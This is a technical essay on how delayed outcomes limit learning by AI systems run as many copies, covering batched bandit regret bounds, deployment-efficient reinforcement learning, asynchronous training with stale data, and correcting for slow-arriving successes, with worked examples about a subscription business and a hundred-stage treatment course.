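- Worst-case regret is the regret on whichever set of options is hardest for the learner. With instant feedback it grows as √(nT). With B rounds it grows as √n · T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−B))), which is almost as good once B reaches about log log T.
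- If the gaps between options have a fixed size, regret with instant feedback grows only as log T. Having only B rounds multiplies it by about T^(1/B), so the learner needs about log T rounds to avoid a large penalty.

The second standard takes more rounds to meet because a learner with instant feedback does so much better under it. For a total of one billion trials, the penalties are:

| Rounds | Regret multiplied by, worst case | Regret multiplied by, fixed gaps | Calendar time at 91 days a round |
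|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4 | 1,000 | 9 months |
| 5 | 1.4 | 63 | 15 months |
| 9 | 1.02 | 10 | 2.2 years |
| 30 | 1 | 2 | 7.5 years |

The table again ignores constants and logarithmic factors, and it assumes enough copies to start each round's trials almost at once.

The algorithm in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) shows where the fixed-gap penalty comes from. With T trials in total and B rounds, it tries each remaining option T^(1/B) times in the first round and multiplies that number by T^(1/B) in every later round. In the last round it uses only the option that looks best. Suppose T is a billion and a learner with instant feedback could recognise a bad option after 3,000 trials. With 30 rounds, the number of trials doubles each round, and the learner drops the option after about 4,000. With nine rounds, it needs about 11,000. With three,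 the first round of 1,000 trials is too short to identify the bad option, and the second adds a million more.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a bad trial does. An operator testing copies in a simulator can accept a thousandfold penalty if computing is cheap. The subscription business would lose customers through bad trials, and adding copies would make it lose them faster.

Gao and colleagues proved that a learner that chooses the length of each round based on earlier results does essentially no better than one that follows the best schedule fixed in advance. The business can therefore plan its rounds before it starts.

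All these bounds assume that each option's average reward stays the same. If rewards can change arbitrarily, Esfandiari and colleagues show that a learner needs at least about √(T/n) rounds to do as well as one that gets instant feedback. For a billion trials of 50 wordings, that is about 4,500 rounds, or more than 1,100 years at 91 days each. This figure allows for the most damaging changes possible, and real customers' tastes don't change that way. Still, a few rounds are enough only if the option that is best in the first round is also best in the last round.

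### What it costs not to know how hard the problem is

A learner that knew the gaps between the options would need very few rounds. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) shows that two rounds are enough for two options with a known gap. The learner tests both options in the first round, for as long as the gap requires, and uses the winner in the second. If it doesn't know the gap, no single schedule is best for every possible gap.

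Tuynman and Degenne found the same pattern for learners that only have to identify the best option. Their method needs at most five rounds if the number of trials the problem requires is known in advance. Otherwise, the number of rounds grows roughly with the logarithm of the ratio between the number of trials this problem requires and the number required by the easiest problem the learner might face. If the problem might need anything from a thousand trials to a billion, the learner has to check its results at several points in between to avoid wasting trials.

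*Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (2023) describes a method that always takes three rounds. It uses as few trials as any method could, but only as the allowed chance of error approaches zero. The final round then needs so many trials that any waste in the earlier rounds is negligible.

Not knowing how hard the problem is can also greatly increase regret when the best option depends on the customer. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (Jiang and Ma, 2025) studies a choice between two options, such as an apology that works better on long-standing customers and a discount that works better on new ones. The difficulty depends on the margin, a measure of how often the two options are almost equally good. A learner with instant feedback does just as well without knowing the margin, but with a small fixed number of rounds, not knowing it multiplies regret by a power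 of T.

For a single customer characteristic whose effect changes at a limited rate, the formula gives a penalty with three rounds that grows as the number of trials, T, raised to a power of 0.1 or more. At a billion trials, a power of 0.1 means a factor of about eight, before constants and logarithmic factors. The penalty disappears once the number of rounds reaches about log log T.

Often the operator can't choose when results arrive. In *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, Qiao and Wu (2026) give the example of a clinical study that releases data only at irregular review dates. They measure the difficulty of a schedule by α, the largest ratio between the number of trials in one round and the total in all earlier rounds. If α is 10, worst-case regret rises by a factor of about three. When the gaps between options are fixed, the increase can be at least 32-fold on the hardest problems,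 and their method limits it to about 100-fold.

For the first round, when the learner has no data, α is the number of trials. The business with 10,000 copies sends 18 million replies before its first result arrives, so trying new wordings on every customer would be a very bad way to start. It can instead test the new wordings on a small share of customers and send everyone else the old reply.

A learner also needs enough memory to manage with few rounds. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both*, proved that a learner with W bits of memory choosing among n options needs at least about n/W rounds to keep worst-case regret near its minimum. A learner that can't store results for every option has to test them in groups, one group per round. With a million options and room for the results of a thousand, it would need on the order of a thousand rounds. Memory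 isn't a problem for the business testing fifty wordings, because it only has to store two counts for each.

A long list of options doesn't necessarily require more rounds if results for one option help predict results for others. For example, a 10% discount probably works about as well as an 11% one. Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026) study options whose rewards vary smoothly in this way in *Batched Kernelized Bandits*, and find that about log log T rounds are again enough. One of the schedules they discuss would use at most six rounds for a billion trials.

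### How copies avoid testing the same option

Elimination divides the work among copies automatically, because a central learner sets how many trials each option gets. If each copy instead chooses for itself, using the same data and the same fixed rule, they may all choose the same option. If they do, and each outcome takes 90 days to observe, 10,000 copies would test only one wording per round and need more than 12 years to test 50.

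Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of this duplication in simulations. In one, each agent had to pick one of ten routes, could not switch, and saw a reward only at the end. The agents set off at different times and shared every result immediately. One group followed a common rule, upper confidence bound, which picks the option with the highest plausible value. Agents with the same information all picked the same route, the one they were least sure about. Agents in the other group spread out by chance, and 100 of them achieved the same average regret as 100,000 using upper confidence bound.

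The researchers used a method they call seed sampling to vary what the agents try. Each agent draws a set of random numbers at the start and keeps it. It combines these numbers with the shared data to form its own plausible guess about the rewards, then acts as if the guess were true. Agents with different numbers try different things while data is scarce, and their guesses converge as results come in.

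Keeping the same numbers matters when a trial takes several steps. In another simulation, agents started in the middle of a line of 100 positions and had to reach one end to find out which end held the prize. Agents that drew new numbers at every step kept turning back, so they rarely reached either end, and adding more of them did not help. In a harder search for the best path through a network, 10,000 agents that drew new numbers at every step had 191% more regret than agents using seed sampling, and agents following the fixed rule had 50% more regret than those using seed sampling.

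Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy (2018), in *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, extended seed sampling to neural networks and tested the original version on a simulated cart that must swing a pole upright and balance it. As they added agents, seed sampling soon reached a high score within 20 simulated seconds of learning. Three other methods improved much more slowly or not at all.

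In these simulations, agents could correct a bad division of work as soon as others reported their results. Copies waiting 90 days for an outcome can't do this, so they need a good division of the options before the round starts.

Language models don't reliably spread out across options on their own. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), ten copies of a small Qwen model, each given different information, had to choose which of the others to consult on a set of questions. Without guidance, the copies often settled on a single peer and did worse than copies that chose at random. They did much better when given explicit guidance on how to explore. An operator can avoid the problem by assigning each copy its share of the options.

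Every bound in this section assumes that the options are fixed and that the learner can try any of them in the first round. The business can write 50 apologies before it starts, but it may think of a better one only after seeing why those failed. In some tasks, new options appear only after the learner has made progress.

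## Tasks whose later stages can be explored only after earlier ones are learned

A few rounds may not be enough when a task has many stages and the learner can't try the later ones at the start. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a long medical treatment. If one stage doesn't help, patients may refuse to continue, which leaves too little data to learn what works at the next stage. The number of rounds needed then depends on the number of stages, and extra copies do much less to reduce it.

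### A treatment with a hundred stages

Suppose copies of an AI system choose treatments for patients on a 90-day course with 100 stages. Each stage has ten possible treatments, and only one is right. A patient who gets it moves on to the next stage, and any other patient drops out. The right treatment differs from stage to stage but is the same for every patient. Each copy looks after one patient at a time, and the learner sees all the results when the course ends. Training and release take another day, so a round lasts 91 days.

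With 10,000 copies, the learner can try every possible sequence of four treatments on one patient each. A thousand patients get past the first stage, a hundred past the second, ten past the third and one past the fourth. The treatments that last patient received are the right ones for the first four stages. In the second round, all 10,000 patients receive those treatments and reach stage five, so the learner can work out the next four. Finding the whole course takes 25 rounds, or 6.2 years.

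With 100 million copies, the learner would work out eight stages per round and finish in 13 rounds, or 3.2 years. Each tenfold increase in copies adds only one stage per round. The learner would need 10^100 patients to solve all 100 stages in a single round.

### Why the limit applies to every learner

Huang and colleagues proved that no way of exploring avoids this problem. They measure an algorithm by its deployment complexity, the number of rounds it needs to find a policy that is, with high probability, within a set error of the best one. Each round may collect up to N episodes. N can be large, but the operator must fix it in advance, and it may grow only as a fixed power of the task's size (polynomially), not exponentially.

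Two numbers describe the size of the task. The horizon, H, is the number of actions in an episode (100 in the example). The dimension, d, is the number of features needed to predict the reward and the next situation from the current situation and action. In tasks like the treatment course, d is proportional to the number of options at each stage, so the calculations below use d = 10.

Even if copies may act at random or follow different policies, the number of rounds in the worst case is at least of order

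H / log_d(NH)

The proof uses tasks much like the treatment course:

1. Before the first round, the learner has no data, so its choices can't depend on which treatments are right. The first L stages allow d^L different sequences. The learner's chances of picking each of them add up to 1, so its chance of picking the right one, averaged over all such tasks, is 1/d^L per patient. With N patients, the chance that anyone gets through L stages is at most N/d^L.
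2. Suppose no patient has yet got past a certain stage. The results so far would be the same whatever the right treatments are beyond it, so the learner knows nothing about them. Even if it brings every patient to that stage in the next round, the chance that anyone gets L stages further is again at most N/d^L.
3. If L is about log_d(NH), that chance is at most 1/H. A learner with far fewer than H rounds will probably never make such a jump. Each round therefore extends the explored part of the task by no more than about log_d(NH) stages.
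4. A learner that hasn't explored the last stage has to guess there, and most guesses are wrong.

With the constants included, any learner has at least an 18% chance of failing on some task unless it has more than (H − 2)/(2⌈log_d(NH)⌉) rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. For d = 10 and H = 100, this gives:

| Episodes per round | log_d(NH) | Rounds, constants dropped | Calendar time at 91 days a round | Rounds, constants included |
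|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 17 | 4.2 years | at least 9 |
| 100 million | 10 | 10 | 2.5 years | at least 5 |

Ignoring constants, ten thousand times as much experience saves seven rounds, or 21 months. The treatment course needs more rounds than the table shows, 25 and 13, because the proof allows for lucky guesses and rounds numbers in the learner's favour.

Huang and colleagues show that even when the same rules apply at every stage, the number of rounds still grows roughly with H or d, whichever is smaller, because some situations are many steps from the start. In the video game Breakout, for example, a beginner never sees a wall with most of its bricks gone.

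*Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar limit for a learner that must also earn high rewards while it learns. With H stages, A options at each stage and K episodes, the learner needs at least about H/log_A(K) + log log K rounds. The first term comes from the stages, and the second is the requirement for fixed options. For 100 stages, ten options and a billion episodes, the terms are about 11 and 5, ignoring constant factors.

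### Exploring one stage per round

Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs H rounds, so their lower limit is within a logarithmic factor of the true minimum. The algorithm explores one stage per round. It uses the results so far to find a set of policies that together reach every kind of situation at the next stage, then assigns them to the copies at random. In the treatment course, it would need only ten patients per round but take 100 rounds, or 25 years.

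Huang and colleagues' algorithm needs steeply more episodes as some situations become harder to reach. In *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Qiao and Wang (2022) kept the number of rounds at H and reduced the total episodes to about d²H⁵/ε², where ε is the acceptable error. For d = 10, H = 100 and an error of one point out of a possible 100, that is about a trillion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

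These algorithms rely on copies doing different things. Huang and colleagues prove that if every copy follows the same deterministic policy, always taking the same action in the same situation, the learner needs on the order of dH rounds in the worst case, even with unlimited episodes. In their example, a main path has (d − 1)(H − 1) side branches, one of which is slightly better than the rest. All the copies explore the same branch in a given round, and the learner must try about half the branches to have a good chance of finding the best one. For d = 10 and H = 100, that takes at least 446 rounds, or 111 years.

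### Starting in the middle of a task

In real tasks, a mistake is often less damaging than in these worst cases. Suppose half the patients who get a wrong treatment stay anyway. A random treatment would then keep 55% of patients at each stage, and in the first round one or two of the 10,000 would get through 15 stages rather than four. The learner would need more patients to tell which treatments had helped, but it could start studying later stages much sooner.

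If the operator can start an episode at any stage, the treatment course takes only one round, because ten patients at each of the 100 stages could test all 1,000 combinations of stage and treatment at once. Huang and colleagues say their limit can fall if episodes start from a wide enough spread of situations, or if every situation is within a few steps of the start. An operator may be able to do this for a programming task by saving the work at different points and restarting from there, but a doctor can't start a patient at stage 50 without going through the first 49 stages.

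How much restarts help depends on where the learner can restart. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) distinguishes a simulator that can start anywhere from one that can only return to situations the learner has already seen. Returning to stage 5 of the treatment course would save repeating the first four stages, but it wouldn't show the learner what happens at stage 50.

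Krishnamurthy and colleagues study a learner that tries to find a policy nearly as good as the best one on a given list. They prove that the learner can still need an unmanageable number of episodes if it can only return to situations it has seen, or can only start from a well-chosen spread of situations. If it can do both, the number becomes manageable for tasks in which a few underlying states produce a large variety of observations. Restarts alone therefore don't make every long task learnable in a manageable number of episodes.

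Even a learner that can start anywhere may need several rounds. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) studies a learner that can ask about any action in any situation. It is told the exact reward and probabilities of what happens next, so there is no noise to average out. The paper proves that if the total number of questions is polynomial in the dimension d, the learner needs at least on the order of log log d rounds in the worst case, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for every d.

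These tasks are difficult because an action's value includes the value of whatever comes after it. From each answer, the learner finds out which situation comes next, but not how good that situation is. In the hardest tasks, the learner still knows nothing about a block of roughly d^(1/4) dimensions after the first round of questions. It can aim its next questions at that block, but a smaller block of roughly d^(1/16) dimensions will still be unknown, and so on. The learner can finish only once the block is small enough to cover with a polynomial number of questions.

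This requirement grows extremely slowly, with log log d rising only from 2.6 to 3.3 as d rises from a million to a trillion. Johnson and colleagues' proof applies to tasks with no fixed last stage, where later rewards count for less, and it requires infinitely many possible actions. If the task is small enough to list every situation and action, one round of free questions is enough. The result matters mainly because earlier work had left open whether two rounds are always enough.

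### Exploring with an imperfect simulator

A simulator can run through thousands of rounds before the first real result arrives, but a policy that works in simulation may fail in reality. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a simulator can still be useful for training a set of policies to explore a task rather than solve it. Small errors in the simulator do less harm to exploration, because finding out how an object moves only requires touching it in various ways, while pushing it to an exact spot takes precise movements.

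For tasks with a suitable structure, exploration policies learned in a simulator can provably reduce the number of real episodes needed from exponential to polynomial. The simulator has to be reasonably close to reality, and every situation in it must be reachable. After learning from data that these policies had collected, a real robot arm succeeded in all six trials of a puck-pushing task. A policy transferred directly from the simulator failed all six times.

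Wagenmaker and colleagues counted real episodes, not rounds. But in a task like the treatment course, exploration policies that get patients through many stages at once would also save rounds. A simulator could provide such policies if it correctly predicted which treatments keep patients on the course, even if it was wrong about how much each one helps.

### What prior knowledge can replace

Knowledge of the task can do the same. Suppose the system starts with some medical knowledge and picks the right treatment with the same probability at every stage. The table shows roughly how many rounds it would need to solve the treatment course, counting a stage as solved if at least one patient is likely to get past it.

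| Chance of picking the right treatment | Rounds with 10,000 copies | Rounds with 100 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (random guess) | 25 | 13 |
| 50% | 8 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 1 |
| 95% | 1 | 1 |

With 10,000 copies, raising the chance from 10% to 50% saves 17 rounds, while giving a system that guesses at random ten thousand times as many copies saves 12.

*Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of the last row. C* is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the best policy takes an action in a situation to how often a starting policy does. The operator can run the starting policy for a single round and learn from the results. The number of episodes needed is proportional to C*, and also grows with the number of situations and the cube of the horizon.

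In the treatment course, C* is about 170 if the chance of picking the right treatment at each stage is 95%, and about 38,000 if it is 90%. At 50% it is about 10^30, far too large for one round. If the starting policy never picks the right treatment at some stage, C* is infinite, and running that policy on more copies will never get a patient past that stage. Xie and colleagues also consider a starting policy that is good only up to a certain stage. A method that uses such a policy for the early stages and explores the later ones can need fewer episodes than either approach alone.

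*Policy Finetuning in Reinforcement Learning via Design of Experiments using Offline Data* (Zhang and Zanette, 2023) shows how to use past records to design a single exploration policy, which can then run without updates. Without such records, a learner may need exponentially many episodes to succeed in one round.

The records must contain roughly H² examples of each step that the exploration policy relies on, where H is the number of stages. For a task with 100 stages, that is 10,000 examples, before constants and logarithmic factors. This is enough to plan the exploration, but finding the best policy takes further trials. The method finds a nearly optimal policy only within the part of the task that the records cover well. A hospital with good records of the first 40 stages could explore those in one round, but would need later rounds to explore the other 60.

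### Whether pretraining has the same effect

A language model's pretraining, in which it learns from a huge collection of text before practising any task, might provide this kind of starting policy. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyses how much pretraining helps in a simplified mathematical model. The analysis uses a coverage coefficient, which is roughly the number of responses the pretrained model would have to write before a good one appeared by chance.

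A learner can provably manage with a modest number of rewards even if coverage is poor. However, it still needs a lot of computing, because it must generate at least roughly as many responses as the coverage coefficient, up to a limit that depends on how far training may move the model from its starting point. Good pretraining therefore saves computing in this setting, but it isn't necessary for learning from few rewards.

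With further assumptions, it is enough for the model to cover each token rather than whole responses. A model that gives each correct token a 50% chance has a coverage coefficient of 2 per token, but about 10^30 for a response of 100 tokens. The method works because a program can return to any point in a text and try a different continuation. A learner treating patients can't return a patient to an earlier state to try a different treatment, and it doesn't know in advance how a patient will react.

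Foster and colleagues count the rewards and computing needed for learning, but not the rounds of feedback, so their results don't prove that pretraining shortens learning when each reward takes 90 days. Xie and colleagues' theorem shows that one round can be enough, but only if the starting policy covers the best policy. It is still a conjecture that pretraining gives language models such coverage of long tasks with slow outcomes. Coverage probably varies between tasks, since pretraining data contains far more about some tasks than others.

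It is also unclear how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could already do. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) examines whether deliberate exploration can do more than "sharpen" the original model, which means raising the probability of good responses it already produces. In its experiments, using the model's internal representations to choose varied responses usually found correct answers more efficiently than random sampling. If training mostly sharpens, a pretrained system might learn a long task within a few rounds when it already gets most stages right, but make little progress when the task includes a step it would almost never try.

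## Updating before the slowest outcomes arrive

The calculations so far assume that every outcome takes equally long to arrive. Real delays vary, and a synchronous learner, which updates only when every copy has reported, must wait for the slowest. An asynchronous learner updates with whatever has arrived, so it can fit many more updates into the same time. However, some of its data is stale, meaning an older policy produced it, and the early outcomes may not be typical of the rest.

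### Why more copies can lengthen a round

Suppose the subscription business also has its copies chase unpaid bills, one customer each, and an episode ends when the customer pays. Payment takes ten days on average, and a customer who hasn't paid yet is equally likely to pay on any given day, however old the bill is. With N unpaid bills, the first payment arrives after 10/N days on average, the next after another 10/(N − 1) days, and so on down to the last customer, who takes another ten days. The average wait for the slowest payment is therefore

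10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ 10 × (ln N + 0.58) days

Each tenfold increase in copies adds about 23 days to the wait for the slowest customer. The wait grows much faster if a few customers take extremely long. In the last column below, the average is still ten days, but the share of customers who haven't paid after t days falls only as 1/t², so the wait for the slowest grows with the square root of N.

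| Copies | Wait for the slowest, steady chance of payment | Wait for the slowest, a few extreme delays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 10 days |
| 100 | 52 days | 89 days |
| 10,000 | 98 days | 2.4 years |
| 1 million | 144 days | 24 years |

A synchronous loop can therefore get slower as it gets bigger. Most of the wait is for the slowest few outcomes. With 10,000 copies and a steady chance of payment, 99% of customers pay within 46 days, and waiting for the last 1% takes another 52.

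Some language model responses take much longer to finish than others, and these stragglers can hold up training. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system that doesn't wait for them. Slides for *AReaL* give the example of a batch of ten-minute episodes that includes a single two-hour one, which leaves most of the chips idle until it ends. According to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours to generate one batch of long responses, while the chips reserved for training do nothing. All 16 open-source training libraries in its survey let generation and training run at the same time.

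### How an asynchronous loop works

In AReaL, one group of chips generates responses continuously. A separate service scores each finished response and puts it in a buffer. Whenever the buffer holds a full batch, a second group of chips trains on it and sends the new weights to the first group. The first group pauses, loads the weights and continues its half-finished responses, so a long response may begin under one policy and end under another. The manual for OpenRLHF, another training library, describes the same technique in *Async Training & Partial Rollout*.

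Data can go stale because the model is updated while a copy is producing an episode or while the finished episode waits in the buffer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates these two sources and proposes a method that accounts for both when deciding which episodes to reject. If outcomes took 90 days, nearly all the staleness would build up before the episode ended.

Stale data can mislead a learner because it reflects the old policy's mix of actions. Suppose the old policy offered a discount in half of its replies and the current policy does so in a tenth. The old data contains five times too many discounts. Importance weighting corrects the mix by multiplying each outcome by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Outcomes of discounts get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and those of other replies get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

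This correction makes the estimate noisier. If w is the weight of each outcome, N weighted outcomes are worth about (Σw)²/Σw² fresh ones. In this example, 10,000 stale outcomes are worth about 6,100 fresh ones. In long episodes, the weights of successive actions multiply. If each of 100 actions is 5% more likely under the current policy, the whole episode has a weight of 131, and a few such episodes can dominate a batch. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) weights each token separately and caps the weight at 5, which reduces the noise but introduces a small systematic error.

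Clipping, which keeps training from moving the policy too far, also needs adjusting. It normally measures distance from the policy that produced the data. If that policy is old, clipping keeps the current policy too close to an older, worse version. Fu and colleagues instead measure distance from the policy just before the current training step, and use importance weights to correct for the data coming from an older policy.

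They also limit staleness directly, by starting a new response only if it will stay within a set number of policy versions of the learner. A limit of zero makes the loop synchronous. They allowed four versions for programming and eight for maths. Because the limit delays new responses, the system doesn't have to throw old ones away. A rule that discarded the stalest data would mostly discard long episodes, since more updates happen before they finish.

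### How much time asynchronous training saves

Fu and colleagues compared AReaL with a synchronous version of the same system, using the same number of chips and training steps. The scores are percentages. For the maths models they are on AIME problems, and for the others they are on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

| Model and task | Hours, synchronous | Hours, asynchronous | Speed-up | Score, synchronous | Score, asynchronous |
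|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, maths | 41.0 | 14.8 | 2.8 | 42.0 | 42.2 |
| 7 billion, maths | 57.7 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| 14 billion, programming | 48.8 | 21.9 | 2.2 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| 32 billion, programming | 51.1 | 31.1 | 1.6 | 61.2 | 61.0 |

Piché and colleagues found that, on 128 chips, their system trained a model with 7 billion parameters on maths about twice as fast as a system that alternates between writing enough responses for 32 updates and training on them. They partly estimated the slower system's speed instead of running it on all 128 chips. In *RLAX* (2025), which describes a training system for Google's TPU chips, accepting staler data cut the average training step from 75 seconds to 45.

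All these gains come from keeping chips busy. Piché and colleagues note that when computing power is plentiful, the time it takes to write a response and the environment's feedback delay limit speed. Asynchronous updates would let the subscription business update before its slowest-paying customers had paid, but a typical payment would still take just as long to arrive.

### How much staleness a learner can tolerate

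Fu and colleagues also trained their smallest model under different staleness limits, with and without their change to clipping. The model scored 29.3% on AIME before this training.

| Maximum staleness, in policy versions | Score with usual clipping | Score with modified clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
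| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With the usual clipping and a staleness limit of four versions, the model finished worse than it started. It also did worse than with a limit of eight, possibly because each score comes from a single run. The modified clipping kept the drop in score to about one point at limits up to eight, but couldn't make up for staleness when there was no limit.

The age of training data, measured in updates, is only a rough guide to the harm it does. In experiments by Piché and colleagues, the alternating system became unstable at 32 updates per batch of responses, and training failed at 64. Their own system used some tokens that were about 50 updates old, but only the opening tokens of long responses were that old. Measured by effective sample size, its data was as close to fresh as that of the alternating system with eight updates per batch.

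The learning rate also affects how stale the copies' policy can safely get. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Llama models on maths with GRPO, a common method that scores each response against others to the same problem. They refreshed the copies' policy every 8, 16 or 32 updates, with no correction for staleness. Training stayed stable when the number of updates between refreshes, multiplied by the learning rate, was at most 1.6 × 10^−6, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10^−6 or more. Doubling the number of updates between refreshes therefore roughly halved the highest safe learning rate.

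If the same rule held for the subscription business, more frequent updates would help little. Switching from weekly to daily updates on 90-day-old outcomes would make the data seven times as stale, measured in updates, so each update would have to be a seventh of the size. The policy would move about as far in 90 days either way. This extrapolates a long way from small models, mostly with one run per setting, and correcting for staleness might allow larger updates.

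Some runs improved before they collapsed, so early progress did not show that a run was stable. Lowering the learning rate sometimes only delayed the collapse, in the most extreme case from 32 updates to 320. An operator whose outcomes take 90 days to arrive would not see rewards fall until 90 days after the policy had gone wrong.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, trained models on far staler data. In their comparison, standard training collected new responses 1,024 times during 4,096 updates, while their method collected them four times and made 1,024 updates on each set. Their method matched or beat standard training on four of five models and was 1.53 times as fast on average.

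The main difficulty was setting the clipping range. The usual range starts to ignore updates once a token has become about 20% more or less likely, so the learner discarded too much useful data and its accuracy levelled off early. With a much wider range, it learned quickly and then collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to low-scoring responses. Repeated updates had made some tokens in these responses almost impossible under the current policy, but the learner kept making large changes based on the tokens that followed, which the policy would now hardly ever reach. Leaving such responses out kept training stable.

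If each collection of responses took 91 days, 1,024 collections would take 255 years and four would take one year. Many copies could gather the data for each of the four collections in parallel, so here more copies could replace rounds. However, these models had learned a lot of maths before the experiment, and a program could check every answer. On a task like the hundred-stage treatment course, extra updates on old data wouldn't show the learner what happens at stages that no patient has reached.

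Results from other studies differ on how harmful staleness is. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a method that doesn't use importance weights scored between 46.3% and 46.6% on maths tests whether the copies got a new policy every 8 updates or every 128. But in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), every method tested lost accuracy as the number of updates per set of responses rose from 4 to 16. The tolerable amount of staleness evidently depends on the training method, so an operator would have to test it for each system.

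### What delay costs over a long deployment

Training runs that last hours can't show what delay costs over years of use. Joulani and colleagues calculated this cost in terms of regret. If each option's average reward stays the same, outcomes for one option are interchangeable, and the learner can use them in whatever order they arrive. Expected regret is then at most

regret without delay + Σ (gap × largest number of outcomes pending)

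The sum covers all the options, and an option's gap is how far its average reward falls below that of the best option. With a constant delay, this extra loss stops growing once the first outcomes have arrived.

Suppose the business chooses between an apology that keeps 82% of customers and one that keeps 77%. With 10,000 copies, it has 18 million outcomes pending, so using the worse apology for the 90-day delay would lose it at most an extra 5% of 18 million, or 900,000 customers. Over ten years and 730 million replies, that is 0.12% of customers. Doubling the copies would double both the loss and the number of replies, so the percentage would stay the same.

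If rewards can change in any way, delay multiplies regret instead. Each of the 91 separate learners in the rotation described earlier gets only 1/91 of the experience. When regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of choices made, the upper limit on regret becomes √91, or about 9.5, times as high. This penalty never fades, because the learner has to keep adapting.

Delay may hurt a learner less if it sees only the result of its own choice, and not what the other options would have earned. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) cites a proof that the best achievable regret for such a learner grows as √((A + d)K), for A options, K choices and a delay of d choices. By this formula, a delay of 90 choices makes regret 6.8 times as high as without delay for two options, but only 1.7 times as high for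 50. Delay adds less with 50 options because exploring them already takes many trials.

These guarantees can still be useful when a few outcomes arrive extremely late. Qiu, Esposito and Zhang (2025), in *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback*, note that for one class of problems, earlier limits on regret grew with the longest delay, so a single missing outcome could make those limits useless. Their limit depends on either how many outcomes are missing at once or the total of all the delays, whichever gives the lower limit. Lancewicki and colleagues' limits for tasks with several steps also depend mainly on the total delay.

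Most deployments fall between a fixed world and one that changes in the worst possible way. If the best reply changes at random, once a year on average, a 90-day-old finding has a 78% chance of still being true. If it changes every 90 days on average, the chance is 37%. If the better of two replies switches exactly every 90 days, a learner that always follows the latest results will choose the worse one every time.

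Importance weights can't fix this, because they correct for changes in the policy, not in the world. More copies help a little by providing enough recent data for the learner to ignore older results, but even its newest results are 90 days old.

### When fast outcomes look better than they are

The fixed loss that Joulani and colleagues found for a stable world also depends on an outcome's delay being unrelated to whether it is good or bad. This often isn't true. For example, a customer's return is recorded on the day it happens, but nothing is recorded if the customer never comes back.

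Suppose the business wants to win back former customers. Strategy A is a one-day discount, which persuades 30% of them to return. Strategy B is a free 60-day trial, after which 60% subscribe. The business tries each strategy on 10,000 people. On day 30, A has 3,000 successes and B has none, so a learner that counts pending outcomes as failures will choose A. Increasing each group to a million people would make the learner more confident in A without correcting the mistake.

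The mistake can last beyond day 60. If the business starts equal numbers of both trials every day and compares the running totals, A stays ahead until day 119, because so many of B's trials are still too recent to have succeeded. If the learner drops B before then, it may never discover its mistake.

Olivier Chapelle (2014) developed the standard correction in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising*, which deals with purchases that people make some time after clicking on an advertisement. Chapelle's method estimates both how likely a purchase is and how long it takes. Let p be the probability that a trial eventually succeeds, and F(t) the share of successes that arrive within t days. The probability that a trial has shown no success after t days is

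1 − p·F(t)

Trials that have not yet succeeded include some that will fail and some that will succeed later, so the method treats them all as undecided. The learner looks for the values of p and F that best fit the successes so far, their timing and the number of undecided trials.

F(30) is 1 for strategy A, so anyone who hasn't returned by day 30 counts as a failure. It is 0 for strategy B, so the learner can't infer anything about p from the lack of successes. On day 30, the correction therefore only stops the learner from concluding that B is worse, which is a reason to keep trying B but doesn't show that B is better.

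The correction can do more if some successes arrive early. Suppose B's successes arrive with an exponential delay that averages 60 days. By day 30, 39% of the eventual successes have arrived, so 24% of B's trials have succeeded and A still looks better. Dividing 24% by 39% gives B's true success rate of about 60%. Leaving out the undecided trials would make B's rate appear to be 100%, because every decided trial of B is a success.

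This calculation requires the learner to know how long B's successes usually take. If B is new, a result of 24% by day 30 could also come from a strategy that succeeds only 30% of the time, with an average delay of 19 days. Earlier results can help distinguish the two, since 13.3% of trials would have succeeded by day 15 in the original case and 16.2% in this one. With 100 trials, the typical error is about 3.4 percentage points, which is too large to tell them apart. With 10,000, it is about a third of a point, which is small enough.

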